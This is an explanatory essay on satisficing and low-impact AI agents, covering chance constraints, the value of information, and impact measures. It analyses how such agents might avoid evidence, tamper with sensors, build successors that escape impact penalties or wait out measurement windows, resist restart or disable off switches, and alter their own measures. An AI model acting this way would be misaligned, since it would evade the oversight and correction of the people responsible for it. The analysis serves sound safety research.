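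Correct updating doesn't prevent this. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) explains that the average of an agent's possible later beliefs must equal its present belief. The supplier can't lower the agent's estimate on average, but can arrange for it to land just below the threshold most of the time. Against the agent with M = 100, an honest alarm can trigger the heavy plan at most a third of the time, and by the agent's own estimate the alarm never does any harm.

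### Free information that the agent would pay to avoid

Suppose the agent's wire is good with probability 0.9, and someone offers to tell the agent for free whether the wire is good. The agent can't randomize.

If it refuses, it uses the cheap plan, which gives (0.92, 1). If it accepts, it will use the cheap plan with good wire. With bad wire, the cheap plan's chance falls to 0.2 and the rule requires the heavy plan. Its expected impact is then

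0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9

and its chance of success is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995. Both results meet the threshold, so the agent prefers the one with less impact. Beforehand, it would accept up to 1.9 extra units of impact to stay ignorant.

The agent's later actions are sensible enough. An agent with M = 100 would take the same action in each case. But it would also accept up to 5.6 units of impact to get the information, because a gain of 0.075 in the chance of success is worth 7.5 units to it and takes only 1.9 to achieve. The threshold version gives that gain no weight because it had already passed the threshold.

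Pozzi and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. Without a constraint, the expected loss from each plan is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief. The agent always takes the lowest line, so its expected loss forms a dome. The average height of two points on a dome is never above the dome at the point midway between them, so spreading out the agent's beliefs can't raise its expected loss. The threshold replaces the dome with a step. The paperclip agent's impact is 20 when g is below 0.875 and 1 otherwise. At g = 0.9 its impact is already 1, so news can only leave it there or raise it to 20.

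Their own case is a manager who must repair a structure whenever its probability of failure exceeds a legal limit, although she would privately accept more risk. In their numerical example, she would pay up to 14 per cent of the repair cost to prevent an inspection. They also cite an environmental clean-up in which the people responsible limited field sampling to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

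A report with almost no information can have an even larger value to such a manager, positive or negative. If the paperclip agent is exactly at the threshold, a report that is equally likely to move its estimate very slightly up or down raises its expected impact from 1 to 10.5, so it would accept up to 9.5 units of extra impact to avoid the report. If its estimate is just below the threshold, the same report lowers its expected impact from 20 to 10.5, and it would accept up to 9.5 units to get it. A trader could therefore charge for supplying such reports or for withholding them. Pozzi and colleagues prove that a report's value can lie anywhere between minus and plus the full size of the jump, depending on how the report is constructed.

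Other departures from expected utility theory can have similar effects. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) credits the economist Peter Wakker with showing that agents whose preferences don't fit the theory may be averse to information. The exact version of the capped agent, however, never gives anything up to avoid free information, because it satisfies independence and can always act as it would have without the report. Instead, it overvalues information, accepting any finite impact for a report that makes success even slightly more likely.

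The expected-value version behaves like the threshold version here, because a target of nine paperclips is equivalent to a 90 per cent chance of ten. The tolerance version, which measures from the best available plan, avoids information only when it would raise the agent's chance of success by no more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent would accept the report about the wire. But if the wire were good with probability 0.95, the report would raise the agent's chance of success only from 0.96 to 0.9975, so the agent would accept up to 0.95 units of impact to avoid the report.

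### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers came across this problem in the 1970s. Decision analysts measure what a decision maker would gain from learning the complete truth, the expected value of perfect information or EVPI, and from seeing a limited sample, the expected value of sample information or EVSI. Normally neither is negative, and the truth is worth at least as much as a sample. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint in which

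0 > EVSI > EVPI

so that a sample did harm and the complete truth did more.

The paperclip agent shows the same pattern. Suppose a test detects bad wire half the time and never gives a false alarm. It leads to the heavy plan with probability 0.05, so the agent's expected impact is 1.95 and the test is worth −0.95. Knowing for certain which wire it has is worth −1.9. But the pattern isn't general, since the supplier's alarm is worth about −15.2, far less than certain knowledge.

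Charnes and Cooper, who had named chance-constrained programming, replied the following year in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separated two oddities: both values were negative, and knowing the truth was worth less than seeing a sample. They also complained that Blau's wider objections, about Bayesian and classical statistics, were "only adumbrated rather than developed in detail".

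A decade later, Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) used a Bayesian approach to derive values for sample information. Its main results were for models that let the planner take corrective action after a shortfall, and its final section extended them to chance constraints. *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) also took up the earlier exchange, comparing the best results a planner could achieve with different kinds of information.

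LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that Jagannathan had solved a different problem by introducing a utility function. Information behaved normally in the new problem, but that didn't refute Blau's example, which concerned the old one. Jagannathan's *Response* gave a counterexample to a technical step in LaValle's objection, the claim that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments. In the same issue, Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information in terms of chance constraints.

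The two paperclip agents show that LaValle's main point is right, whether or not one accepts the technical step. The threshold agent and the maximizer with M = 100 choose the same plan as each other when they know the wire is good, when they know it is bad, and when they don't know, but the first values the report at −1.9 and the second at +5.6. So matching an agent's actions in each separate problem doesn't show how much it values information. Changing M can't make a maximizer both choose these plans and avoid the report. It would avoid the report only if M were below about 25.3, and then it would keep the cheap plan even with bad wire, so the report wouldn't change its choice.

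This shows that chance constraints can make information harmful by the agent's own criterion, and that no expected-utility maximizer is equivalent to an agent affected in this way. Neither this result nor the broader dispute over chance constraints, which began in 1981, settled whether planners should stop using them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* that the response to their criticism was "only tangential" and left their conclusions unaffected.

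### What the agent might do to its own evidence

An agent that can foresee its later choices may act to avoid new information. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one commenter considers requiring that the agent never let its expected utility fall below the target. The commenter argues that such an agent would "simply blind itself or turn itself off" once it had reached the target, because its estimate can't fall if no new information arrives.

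The threshold version has a motive to blind itself even without that extra requirement. If the paperclip agent expects to learn tomorrow which wire it has, it can disconnect the sensor today. This keeps its result at (0.92, 1), plus the impact of the disconnection, and is worthwhile if that added impact is less than 1.9. The agent could also rig the sensor to always report good wire. It wouldn't have to forget doing this, because a reading it knows is meaningless leaves its estimate at 0.92.

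An agent whose estimate is below the threshold has reason to seek information, but not necessarily the most accurate information. Suppose the wire is good with probability 0.8, so the cheap plan has a 0.84 chance of success, which is below the threshold. The agent can choose between an accurate test and a blurred one that always passes good wire but passes bad wire four times in seven.

| Test | Chance of success | Expected impact |
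|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 20 |
| Accurate | 0.99 | 4.8 |
| Blurred | about 0.904 | about 2.6 |

After the wire passes the blurred test, the probability that it is good is exactly 0.875, and the cheap plan just meets the threshold, so the agent prefers the blurred test. Its beliefs are correct throughout, and it has only chosen which evidence to gather. The exact version and the maximizer with M = 100 would both choose the accurate test.

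A less careful agent could also look for an estimator that gives the answer it needs. Suppose a plan's true chance of success is 0.85 and each estimator has a typical error of 0.03. A single estimator will report at least 0.90 about 5 per cent of the time, but with ten independent estimators, at least one will do so about 39 per cent of the time. If the agent's rule accepts any plan with one passing report, the agent has a reason to keep consulting estimators until one passes the plan, rather than combining all their reports as evidence.

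The definition of the primary goal can also lead to sensor tampering. A false count doesn't make success any more likely if the goal is ten paperclips in the world, but rigging the counter is success if the goal is a counter that reads ten. A plan to rig it might be (0.999, 0.1), and every version of the capped agent would prefer that to making paperclips, as would a maximizer with a finite rate. Minimizing impact gives the agent more reason to tamper, because changing a counter usually disturbs less than running a machine. Smoothing the threshold can't fix this, since the designer has specified the wrong quantity.

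### Fixing the constraint at the start

Evaluating the constraint once, over the agent's whole policy, removes the agent's motive to stay ignorant. After learning that the wire is bad, the agent can still use the low-impact plan, because the plan's success when the wire is good counts towards the overall 90 per cent. Iskandar values information in a similar way, by letting the decision maker choose a complete policy in advance. Some of those policies ignore the information, so more information can't lower the best available score.

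If the agent can also do nothing, with no impact, the report about the wire becomes slightly valuable. As in the earlier example of good and bad days, the agent does nothing when the wire is bad, which yields (0.90, 0.9) and saves 0.1 units of impact.

Randomizing under such a constraint also reduces the jump in expected impact. When the low-impact plan's chance of success falls from 0.900 to 0.899, the agent can restore an overall chance of 0.90 by using the high-impact plan about one time in fifty. Its expected impact then rises from 1 to about 1.37, not to 20. A saboteur who lowers the estimate by 0.001 can therefore trigger the high-impact plan only about 2 per cent of the time.

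These benefits last only as long as the agent doesn't solve the problem again. In *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) show that adding a probability constraint to an ordinary control problem can mean the original plan is no longer optimal when the planner solves the problem again later. The plan stays optimal if decisions depend on both the system's current state and the probability distribution over the states it might have been in. An agent with bad wire would have to account for the 0.9 chance the wire had of being good. This is easy with two kinds of wire, but Carpentier and colleagues call the general calculation intractable in practice.

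Roboticists have criticized the averaging itself. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, point out that a chance constraint on a robot's whole path averages over futures in which the robot observes different things, so a plan can pass because it is very safe after most observations, even if it is dangerous after a few. Earlier planners reduced this problem by also applying the constraint to each belief the robot might reach. For the paperclip agent, that would bring back the heavy plan with bad wire and the motive not to look.

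Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an investor who must limit the probability that wealth ends up below a floor. The investor's best plan leaves the worst states uninsured because they cost the most to insure, so large losses are larger than they would be without the constraint. Basak and Shapiro recommend limiting the expected size of losses instead.

For a capped agent, the nearest equivalent is a minimum value for E[min(u, c)], which makes nine paperclips better than none. This would stop the agent from abandoning a batch just because one paperclip had failed. But when every plan yields either ten paperclips or none, this minimum is the same as the original threshold and has the same jump.

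### Having someone else make the estimate

An outside estimator prevents the agent from choosing the most favorable of ten reports. The jump remains, though, so a supplier can still profit from influencing the estimator. The agent also still has a reason to interfere with its own sensor, and now has a reason to interfere with the estimator's. If the estimator will revise its figure when it learns that the wire is bad, the agent will accept up to 1.9 units of impact to stop it from finding out.

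The estimator therefore needs to control which evidence is collected and when. Pozzi and colleagues note that public regulations can require owners to gather data. The designer could likewise set a schedule of tests that the agent can't cancel or replace with less precise ones, although an agent with access to the equipment may still tamper with it.

Even an unbiased estimator that nobody can influence makes errors, and the agent can exploit them by proposing many plans. Suppose the agent submits 1,000 plans that each have a true success probability of 0.85, and the estimator's typical error is 0.02. About six of the plans will receive an estimate of 0.90 or more by chance. If the agent takes the least disruptive of these, it will fail 15 per cent of the time. The designer can compensate by requiring a higher estimated probability, but the margin has to grow with the number of plans the agent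 can propose.

### Replacing the cliff with a slope

The designer could instead make the threshold gradual. For example, the agent might add a penalty to each plan's impact. The penalty is zero when the chance of success is at least 0.92, rises steadily to 40 units as the chance falls to 0.88, and stays at 40 below that.

This removes the sudden loss. When the cheap plan's chance of success falls from 0.920 to 0.919, its total cost rises from 1 to 2, and the agent keeps it. The agent switches to the heavy plan only when the chance falls below 0.901, where both plans cost 20. But a report that is about 1.3 times as likely if the wire is bad as if it is good still causes the switch, so manipulation is no harder than before.

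The agent also remains averse to information. Without the report, it uses the low-impact plan, whose impact and penalty total 1. With the report, the total is 1 if the wire is good. If the wire is bad, the low-impact plan would total 41, so the agent switches to a plan that totals 20. The average is still 2.9, so the agent would still accept up to 1.9 units of impact to avoid seeing the report. The penalty has no sudden jump, but it is flat above 0.92, so the agent places no value on the extra reliability that information provides.

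Pozzi and colleagues propose penalties and incentives that restore the dome. One option is a charge proportional to the probability of failure. If the charge is 100 units per unit of probability, the agent becomes the maximizer with M = 100, which values the report at +5.6 and requires stronger evidence for more disruptive plans. This removes the need for a threshold, but it also means the agent no longer gives success priority over impact.

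Even this agent should sometimes refuse free information. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that an expected-utility maximizer should always accept free, relevant information. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that this argument assumes the agent is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly. Suppose the maximizer fears that someone will reverse the report about the wire and that it will believe the false version. It would gain 5.6 units from an accurate report and lose 21.6 from a reversed one, so it should refuse the report if the chance of being deceived is above about 21 per cent.

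## Does a preference for low impact stop a satisfied agent from building a maximizer?

A preference for low impact can stop the threshold version from building a maximizer if some plan that doesn't involve building one meets the threshold and the impact measure counts the maximizer's later actions. It doesn't stop the exact version, which will build any successor that makes success even slightly more likely. If the measure misses a successor's later actions, handing the job to a successor may be the plan with the least measured impact, so the preference can lead the agent to build one.

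### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* concerns an agent that is content once E[u] reaches a target. A maximizer in its place would take the option with the highest expected u at every decision, while the satisficer would sometimes take a lower one. So, in general,

E[u, if a maximizer of u exists] ≥ E[u, if a satisficer of u exists]

A satisficer with a complicated plan for meeting its target could instead turn itself into a maximizer, which would then meet the target. Armstrong argues that this is easier for an agent that can rewrite its own code, and concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have very carefully ruled this out. He makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.

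An agent that can't edit its own code could still build a separate maximizer. One commenter considers this the real problem, because a helper built to gather resources may keep gathering them after the first agent is satisfied. Another points out that the helper could be dangerous without being a maximizer, for example if it were a paperclip machine that makes copies of itself.

The inequality shows that a maximizer would meet the target, but many other plans may meet it too. Armstrong reaches his conclusion by adding that becoming a maximizer is easier, which makes ease a second criterion. An agent that ranks the plans that meet the target by impact instead of effort might rank the maximizer last.

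The argument also depends on leaving u uncapped. A commenter objects that Armstrong's agent in effect maximizes min(E[u], 9), and that maximizing E[min(u, 9)] would be more natural. Another comment shows the difference with a choice between a plan that has a 90 per cent chance of making an astronomical number of paperclips and otherwise makes none, and a plan that is certain to make 20. A maximizer of u takes the gamble. With u capped at 9, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the certain plan is worth 9, so an agent that caps u before taking the expectation would be foolish to leave the decision to a maximizer of u.

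The preference for low impact stops the exact version only from building successors that maximize paperclips without a cap. The exact version already maximizes E[min(u, c)] as its first criterion, so the remaining danger is a successor that maximizes the capped goal and ignores impact. The agent has a reason to become one, because calculating impact takes computing time. If using that time to check paperclips raised the chance of success by one in a billion, the exact version would delete its second criterion.

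### The game show

A commenter, BruceyB, describes a case in which a satisficer has to change itself to meet its target. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Sally knows that after winning the toss she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected total before the toss is therefore

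½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below 9. A maximizer would turn down the first offer, so its expected total is

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Becoming a maximizer meets the target and staying a satisficer doesn't, so Sally rewrites herself.

Armstrong added the example to his post. A commenter pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy at the start and followed it, as an agent using updateless decision theory does. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would behave like a maximizer anyway, and that one with limited computing power might become a maximizer as a precaution. The commenter replied that the agent would still be closer to the original satisficer, because it can use its usual tie-break when several strategies meet the target.

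Low impact can help with that tie-break. Sally can reach 9 without becoming a maximizer if she binds herself to refuse the first offer. That changes one decision, whereas becoming a maximizer changes everything she does after the show. If her impact measure counts those later effects, she will choose the smaller change. If she caps her paperclips at 9 before taking the expectation, both strategies are worth 8.5 and she has no reason to change.

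The threshold version has a similar reason to bind itself. In the earlier example of the colleague's coin, the agent paid to lock in the less reliable method because it knew it would otherwise switch after tails. The change it wanted would have made it less disruptive.

### What each version does with a successor

Suppose the paperclip agent can follow plan A, B or C, or build a successor whose only goal is to maximize the chance of having ten paperclips. Call this last option plan S, and suppose it succeeds with probability 0.999. Building the successor has an impact of only 0.5, but the successor will then take over the neighbouring factory and several others, with an impact of 1,000,000.

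| Version | Choice if S = (0.999, 1,000,000) | Choice if S = (0.999, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | S | S |
| Threshold, 0.90 | A | S |
| Tolerance, 0.05 below the best plan | C | S |
| Expected-value, target 9 | A | S |
| Finite rate, M = 1,000 | C | S |

In the middle column, the measure counts everything the successor does. The exact version still builds the successor, because 0.999 is more than 0.98. The threshold and expected-value versions choose A. Armstrong's original satisficer might have chosen S, but a low-impact tie-break prevents that. The tolerance version doesn't build the successor either, but having the option raises its cut-off to 0.949, so it chooses C instead of B.

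The threshold version avoids building the successor only while another plan passes. If the designer asks for 99 per cent, or the wire for the other plans runs out, only S passes, and the agent builds the successor whatever the impact. The agent with a finite rate would still refuse to build it unless M were above about 53 million.

In the right-hand column, the measure counts only the act of building, so every version builds the successor, including the three that accepted less reliable plans. Those three choose S because it disturbs the world least by their own measure, not because they need the extra reliability. A threshold agent with no second criterion would at least have been indifferent between S and the other plans that pass.

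So an agent may build a successor to raise its chance of success or to lower its measured impact. Lowering the threshold weakens the first motive, but removing the second requires a better impact measure.

### Measuring impact by what the agent itself could do

Attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, is vulnerable to the second motive. Armstrong gives a simple example in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. (A subagent is a successor that the first agent builds to act on its behalf.) A robot in a long corridor gets a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Any robot that reaches one of the glowing squares in alcoves along the corridor permanently gains the ability to teleport. To keep the first robot from gaining this ability, the designer penalizes it for any change in how well it could reach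 a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to.

The robot starts two moves from a glowing square, so it could reach the red button in three turns. Suppose each turn of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. The robot's ability to reach the red button is then 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving one step closer to the square would raise it to 0.81 and incur a penalty of about 0.08, and moving one step away would lower it to about 0.66. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest glowing square, and reaches the blue button without becoming able to teleport.

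Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from nearby parts. It stays two moves from a glowing square while it works, so it incurs no penalty, and then it stands still forever. The second robot walks to the glowing square and teleports to the blue button, but the measure registers nothing because the first robot's own abilities haven't changed. A commenter on the post called this kind of gap between an agent's measured and real power the main open challenge in impact measurement.

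For this to work, the first robot has to give up some control. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could send it to the red button, and the impact measure would count this as an increase in the first robot's ability. Armstrong shows in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that the size of the loophole also depends on the baseline. Some measures compare each action with doing nothing on that turn. Under these measures, once the successor exists, the first agent avoids further penalties by doing nothing on every turn. It can avoid a penalty during the building stage by programming the successor to wait two turns and then act freely.

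If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the penalty continues after the successor starts work. The successor has to keep the first agent's measured abilities close to their original level, but it can still do a lot. For example, the first agent isn't allowed to come close to being able to press the red button, but its successor can walk right past the button without pressing it.

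Measures that penalize only a loss of ability are harder to evade by building a successor. In another of Armstrong's examples, the robot has only one set of legs and would have to give them to its successor. It could then no longer reach the red button, so it would be penalized unless the successor obeyed its orders. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) therefore concludes that successors don't directly break measures based on reachability. It adds that a successor can still gain power, and that a powerful enough agent can do great damage while keeping all its old options open.

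The agent can exploit the loophole without a successor. Armstrong's robot could disable its own ability to turn, then walk straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it. Naiff and Goel note that an agent could also persuade a person to do the work. One commenter considered removing the comparison with inaction from the measure, but concluded that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the goals the measure tracks, because the measure can't distinguish a person from a successor.

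### Two agents that back each other up

Another loophole appears when two agents have the same task and each would finish it if the other stopped. Even if the task has an impact of 500, each agent measures its own impact as almost zero, because if it did nothing, the other would do the work and the world would end up much the same. Arbital's *Low impact* credits Armstrong with discovering this problem.

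An agent could also create this situation deliberately by building a backup during its first task. The measure would register no extra impact, because the two agents together do just what one would have done. In the second task, the measure would not count either agent's impact, because the other would have caused it anyway. The obvious fix is to make the agent count the backup's effect on later tasks. But Arbital warns that an agent that minimizes its impact across tasks may try to influence its programmers into giving it less disruptive ones.

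Part of the problem goes away if the agent measures impact against a world in which the AI was never switched on, as *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes. The agent would not have built its backup in that world, so the whole 500 counts toward the agent's impact. But the backup compares the world with one in which only the backup is missing, and it still measures its own impact as almost zero.

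Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so that it plans as though they were switched off. Each of the two agents then expects nobody else to do the task, so the 500 counts in full. But they call this a patch for one issue, and it has a weakness that another of their examples uses. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each supplies one coordinate on the assumption that the other is off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and counts its own output as harmless, but together they deflect the asteroid. Two agents could pass the same test even if their combined work did something terrible.

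### Successors that wait

Any measure that looks ahead for a limited time misses what happens afterwards. Researchers noticed this with simpler delays, such as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it smashes five turns later. They responded with "inaction rollouts", which estimate what would happen over a number of further turns if the agent did nothing more. Naiff and Goel point out that the designer still has to choose enough turns to include the delayed effects.

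A successor can be harder for the impact measure to detect than a vase, because it can deliberately wait until the measurement period ends. If the measure covers the next 24 hours, a successor that starts work on the second day has a measured impact of 0.5, the same as plan S in the right-hand column. Extending the window to a year gives the agent a reason to build a successor that waits longer, and requires the agent to predict its own effects a year ahead.

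Measuring impact over a short window can work if nothing outlasts the window. A commenter on Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) proposes counting only effects outside a sealed box during the next hour, after which people sterilize the box and look inside. The commenter admits that good hardware containment would achieve much the same, and that it's unclear what such a limited system could safely be used for.

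Switching off the first agent doesn't help either. Armstrong writes in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that an AI with a reason to shut itself down after its task may have no reason to shut down its successors.

### Repairs

The simplest repair would be to forbid successors, but the designer would have to define them first. Armstrong asks whether the definition covers a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate, or a pile of rocks with water running through it that works as a slow computer. His best attempt treats a successor as something that reacts and plans. For example, if a meteor that should have a large influence on the future ends up having little, something has probably diverted it. But an agent could program its successor not to react in the way the definition tests for. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he considers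 requiring that the agent's influence end if the agent does. The agent would then have a reason to build powerful successors that carefully undid their previous influence if anyone destroyed the agent.

Measuring what successors do is more promising than trying to recognize them. In Armstrong's 2012 proposal, a "master" AI can take only one action, writing the program for a "disciple" AI. The program travels along a wire, and a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master is penalized for the difference between the world it expects with the disciple and the world it expects without it, as judged by a huge number of measurements such as national incomes and the volume of sewage in each city. The master's goal is capped at a thousand paperclips. Armstrong hopes the master would write a disciple that made a few thousand paperclips and stopped, because taking over the world would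 change too many of the measurements to be worth the gain.

This is the middle column of the table. Armstrong and Levinstein's later version uses the score u − μR, where u is a bounded goal, R is the impact penalty and μ is a fixed weight. Their agent therefore belongs in the finite-rate row. The same impact measure wouldn't restrain the exact version. Naiff and Goel agree that for measures of this type, which depend on the state of the world and not on the agent's abilities, it doesn't matter whether the agent or a successor causes the change.

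The agent might also alter the measure. Armstrong and Levinstein's agent calculates R with its own method of estimating probabilities, and they ask what would happen if it modified that method. An agent committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this argument fully reassuring. If the program defined the method as the output of a particular box, for example, the agent could change what was in the box.

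Recent designs build on this work without closing the gap. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives its agent an explicit action for creating other agents and requires those agents to inherit its ranked values. The paper proves limits on how often such agents will violate those values when their learned estimates contain errors. The proof doesn't show that an agent would choose to build successors like itself, because the design allows no other kind. For the separate case where an attacker overwrites the inherited values, the paper proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The check becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps, but it would pass a successor that waits until after those steps to misbehave.

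*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends attainable utility preservation by allowing scoring functions other than the usual estimates of how well the agent could pursue its goals. It also adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, with a guarantee on how often violations occur. The adjustment makes it easier to set the weight, which Armstrong and Levinstein left to trial and error. But if the score doesn't reflect what a successor does, adjusting the weight won't make the agent take the successor's actions into account.

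### An agent that may not do too well

Armstrong tried another approach in 2017, making maximizing count as failure. The agent in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* has to keep E[u] between two bounds, q and r. It won't simply turn itself into a maximizer of u, because a maximizer might push E[u] above r. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, written at about the same time, he explains why ordinary satisficers lack this protection. A satisficer's test has no upper limit, so whenever some plan passes, the plan with the highest E[u] passes too.

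In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and choose one as its u. Always taking the higher number gives an expected value of 2/3, and choosing at random gives 1/2. If the agent takes the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise chooses at random, the expected value is 25/48, or about 0.52. (The post gives 19/48, which must be a slip, because it is lower than the 1/2 from always choosing at random.) An agent with narrow bounds around 25/48 could adopt this policy, which Armstrong says doesn't correspond to maximizing any natural utility function.

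The upper bound doesn't make the agent safe, because the agent can follow an extreme plan most of the time and otherwise do nothing. Suppose the paperclip agent needs a chance of success between 0.90 and 0.95. Plan S is too reliable by itself, but the agent can build the successor with probability 0.91 and otherwise do nothing, which gives an overall chance of success of about 0.91. If the measure counts only the building, the expected impact is about 0.46, so the agent prefers this mixed plan to plan A. If the measure counts everything the successor does, the agent chooses A, but the threshold version would have done so without an upper bound.

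An agent that refuses to become a maximizer can still be unstable. In Armstrong's other example, three actions set u to 0, 5 and 10, and the agent needs E[u] to be between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. One policy that works is to choose in a cycle, taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5. Every policy that ranks the three actions consistently, without randomizing, averages at most 10/3 or at least 20/3, and so misses the range.

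This agent doesn't have to commit in advance. It can wait to see which action is gone, take 5 if it is still available, and otherwise toss a coin to choose between 0 and 10. But if the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, waiting could leave it with only 0 and 4, and E[u] could then be at most 4. It would do better to rewrite itself beforehand to follow the cycle, which still averages 5. In the discussion, Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and says it will usually turn itself into something else very quickly.

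## Which second criterion keeps the agent modest?

None of the usual second criteria keeps the agent modest if the agent pursues it without limit. Once a plan meets the primary goal, the second criterion determines nearly everything else the agent does, so an uncapped criterion becomes another goal to maximize. An agent that has made its ten paperclips and must now minimize its impact could keep working for years to reduce that impact further. Capping the second criterion too removes most of this incentive, but the agent then needs a way to choose among the plans that meet both limits. Choosing at random from the ways people ordinarily do the job is probably best, though this works only for jobs that people can already do.

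In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong objects that a cap alone leaves the choice among satisfactory plans open. He also lists some signs of a modest agent. Agents with other goals would gain little by reprogramming it or trading with it, and knowing that it exists would help them little in predicting the future. It wouldn't be much help to a paperclip maximizer or much of an obstacle to a paperclip minimizer. Armstrong also suggests testing whether the agent would use imaginary destructive powers if it could do so without giving anything up.

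### Seven criteria for one job

Suppose an agent needs a 90 per cent chance of getting ten paperclips and can achieve that with an hour's work at its bench. The table shows what each second criterion would lead it to do if it optimized that criterion perfectly.

| Second criterion | What the agent minimizes | Extreme optimum | Reason to act after the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least change | difference from a baseline world | hide the paperclips and steer everything else back on course | depends on the baseline |
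| Reachable states | loss of states it could have reached | gain the power to restore anything | depends on the baseline |
| Other goals | any change in its ability to pursue them | stay exactly as capable as before | depends on the baseline |
| Resources or time | energy, material or hours | cut the wire out of the nearest phone line | no, not even to clear up |
| Human behaviour | distance from what people do | imitate a person exactly | if a person would |
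| Early shutdown | time spent switched on | finish in a rush and prevent any restart | yes, if restarts count |
| Random choice | nothing | none | depends on the plans it draws from |

For the first three criteria, the choice of baseline largely determines whether the agent stops. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compare three baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The first is the starting state. In their example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, this baseline gives the agent a reason to take a dish off the belt before a customer can eat it, because eating the sushi is irreversible. The paperclip agent would likewise try to stop its colleagues from using up the stationery.

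The second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This baseline lets the customer eat, but it gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. If the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing on that turn, so the agent can stop after the tenth paperclip without a penalty. But the agent also has no reason to clear up after itself, and Naiff and Goel point out that undoing an action is sometimes desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. If a robot driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so it would incur no penalty for spilling coffee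 in the car, which is less harmful than a crash.

Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues find it hard to define such a default for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's related idea of judging an agent that can hand any decision to a person by comparing its performance with that of an agent that always does so.

The way the agent measures its distance from the baseline also matters. A simple measure depends only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, so any irreversible action incurs the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. This is especially bad for a threshold agent. If every passing plan permanently uses up wire, they all incur the maximum penalty, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking other things.

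Relative reachability avoids this by adding up the losses over all states:

d = average over states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. A world of two vases, each whole or broken, has four states, all reachable while both vases are whole. If travel time doesn't count, breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, so d = 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, so d = 0.75.

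The formula penalizes losses of ability but not gains, which can give the agent a reason to stay switched on. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with this kind of penalty disabled their off switch. Penalizing gains as well stopped this, but it can also prevent the agent from making changes that people want.

Minimizing resources or time gives the agent a clear reason to stop. However, the way to do a job with the least time or resources is often to shift the burden to someone else. For example, an agent that needs wire might take it from the phone line because that is nearest, leaving someone else to repair the line.

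Rewarding early shutdown has the same fault, because it favours haste. If the agent minimizes the total time it will ever be switched on, it also has a reason to stop people from restarting it. Arbital mentions an agent that takes over all matter to make sure it stays off. If only the first shutdown counts, the agent has no reason to prevent a restart, but it also doesn't care what it leaves running.

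Closeness to human behaviour needs a record of what people do. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, suggest measuring it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of

(the agent's probability of an action) / (a person's probability of that action)

over the actions the agent takes. Taking an action for certain that people take one time in a thousand adds about 6.9, and taking one that people never take adds infinity. The agent is therefore as modest as the people it copies. If they finish an order of ten and start on the next, so will the agent.

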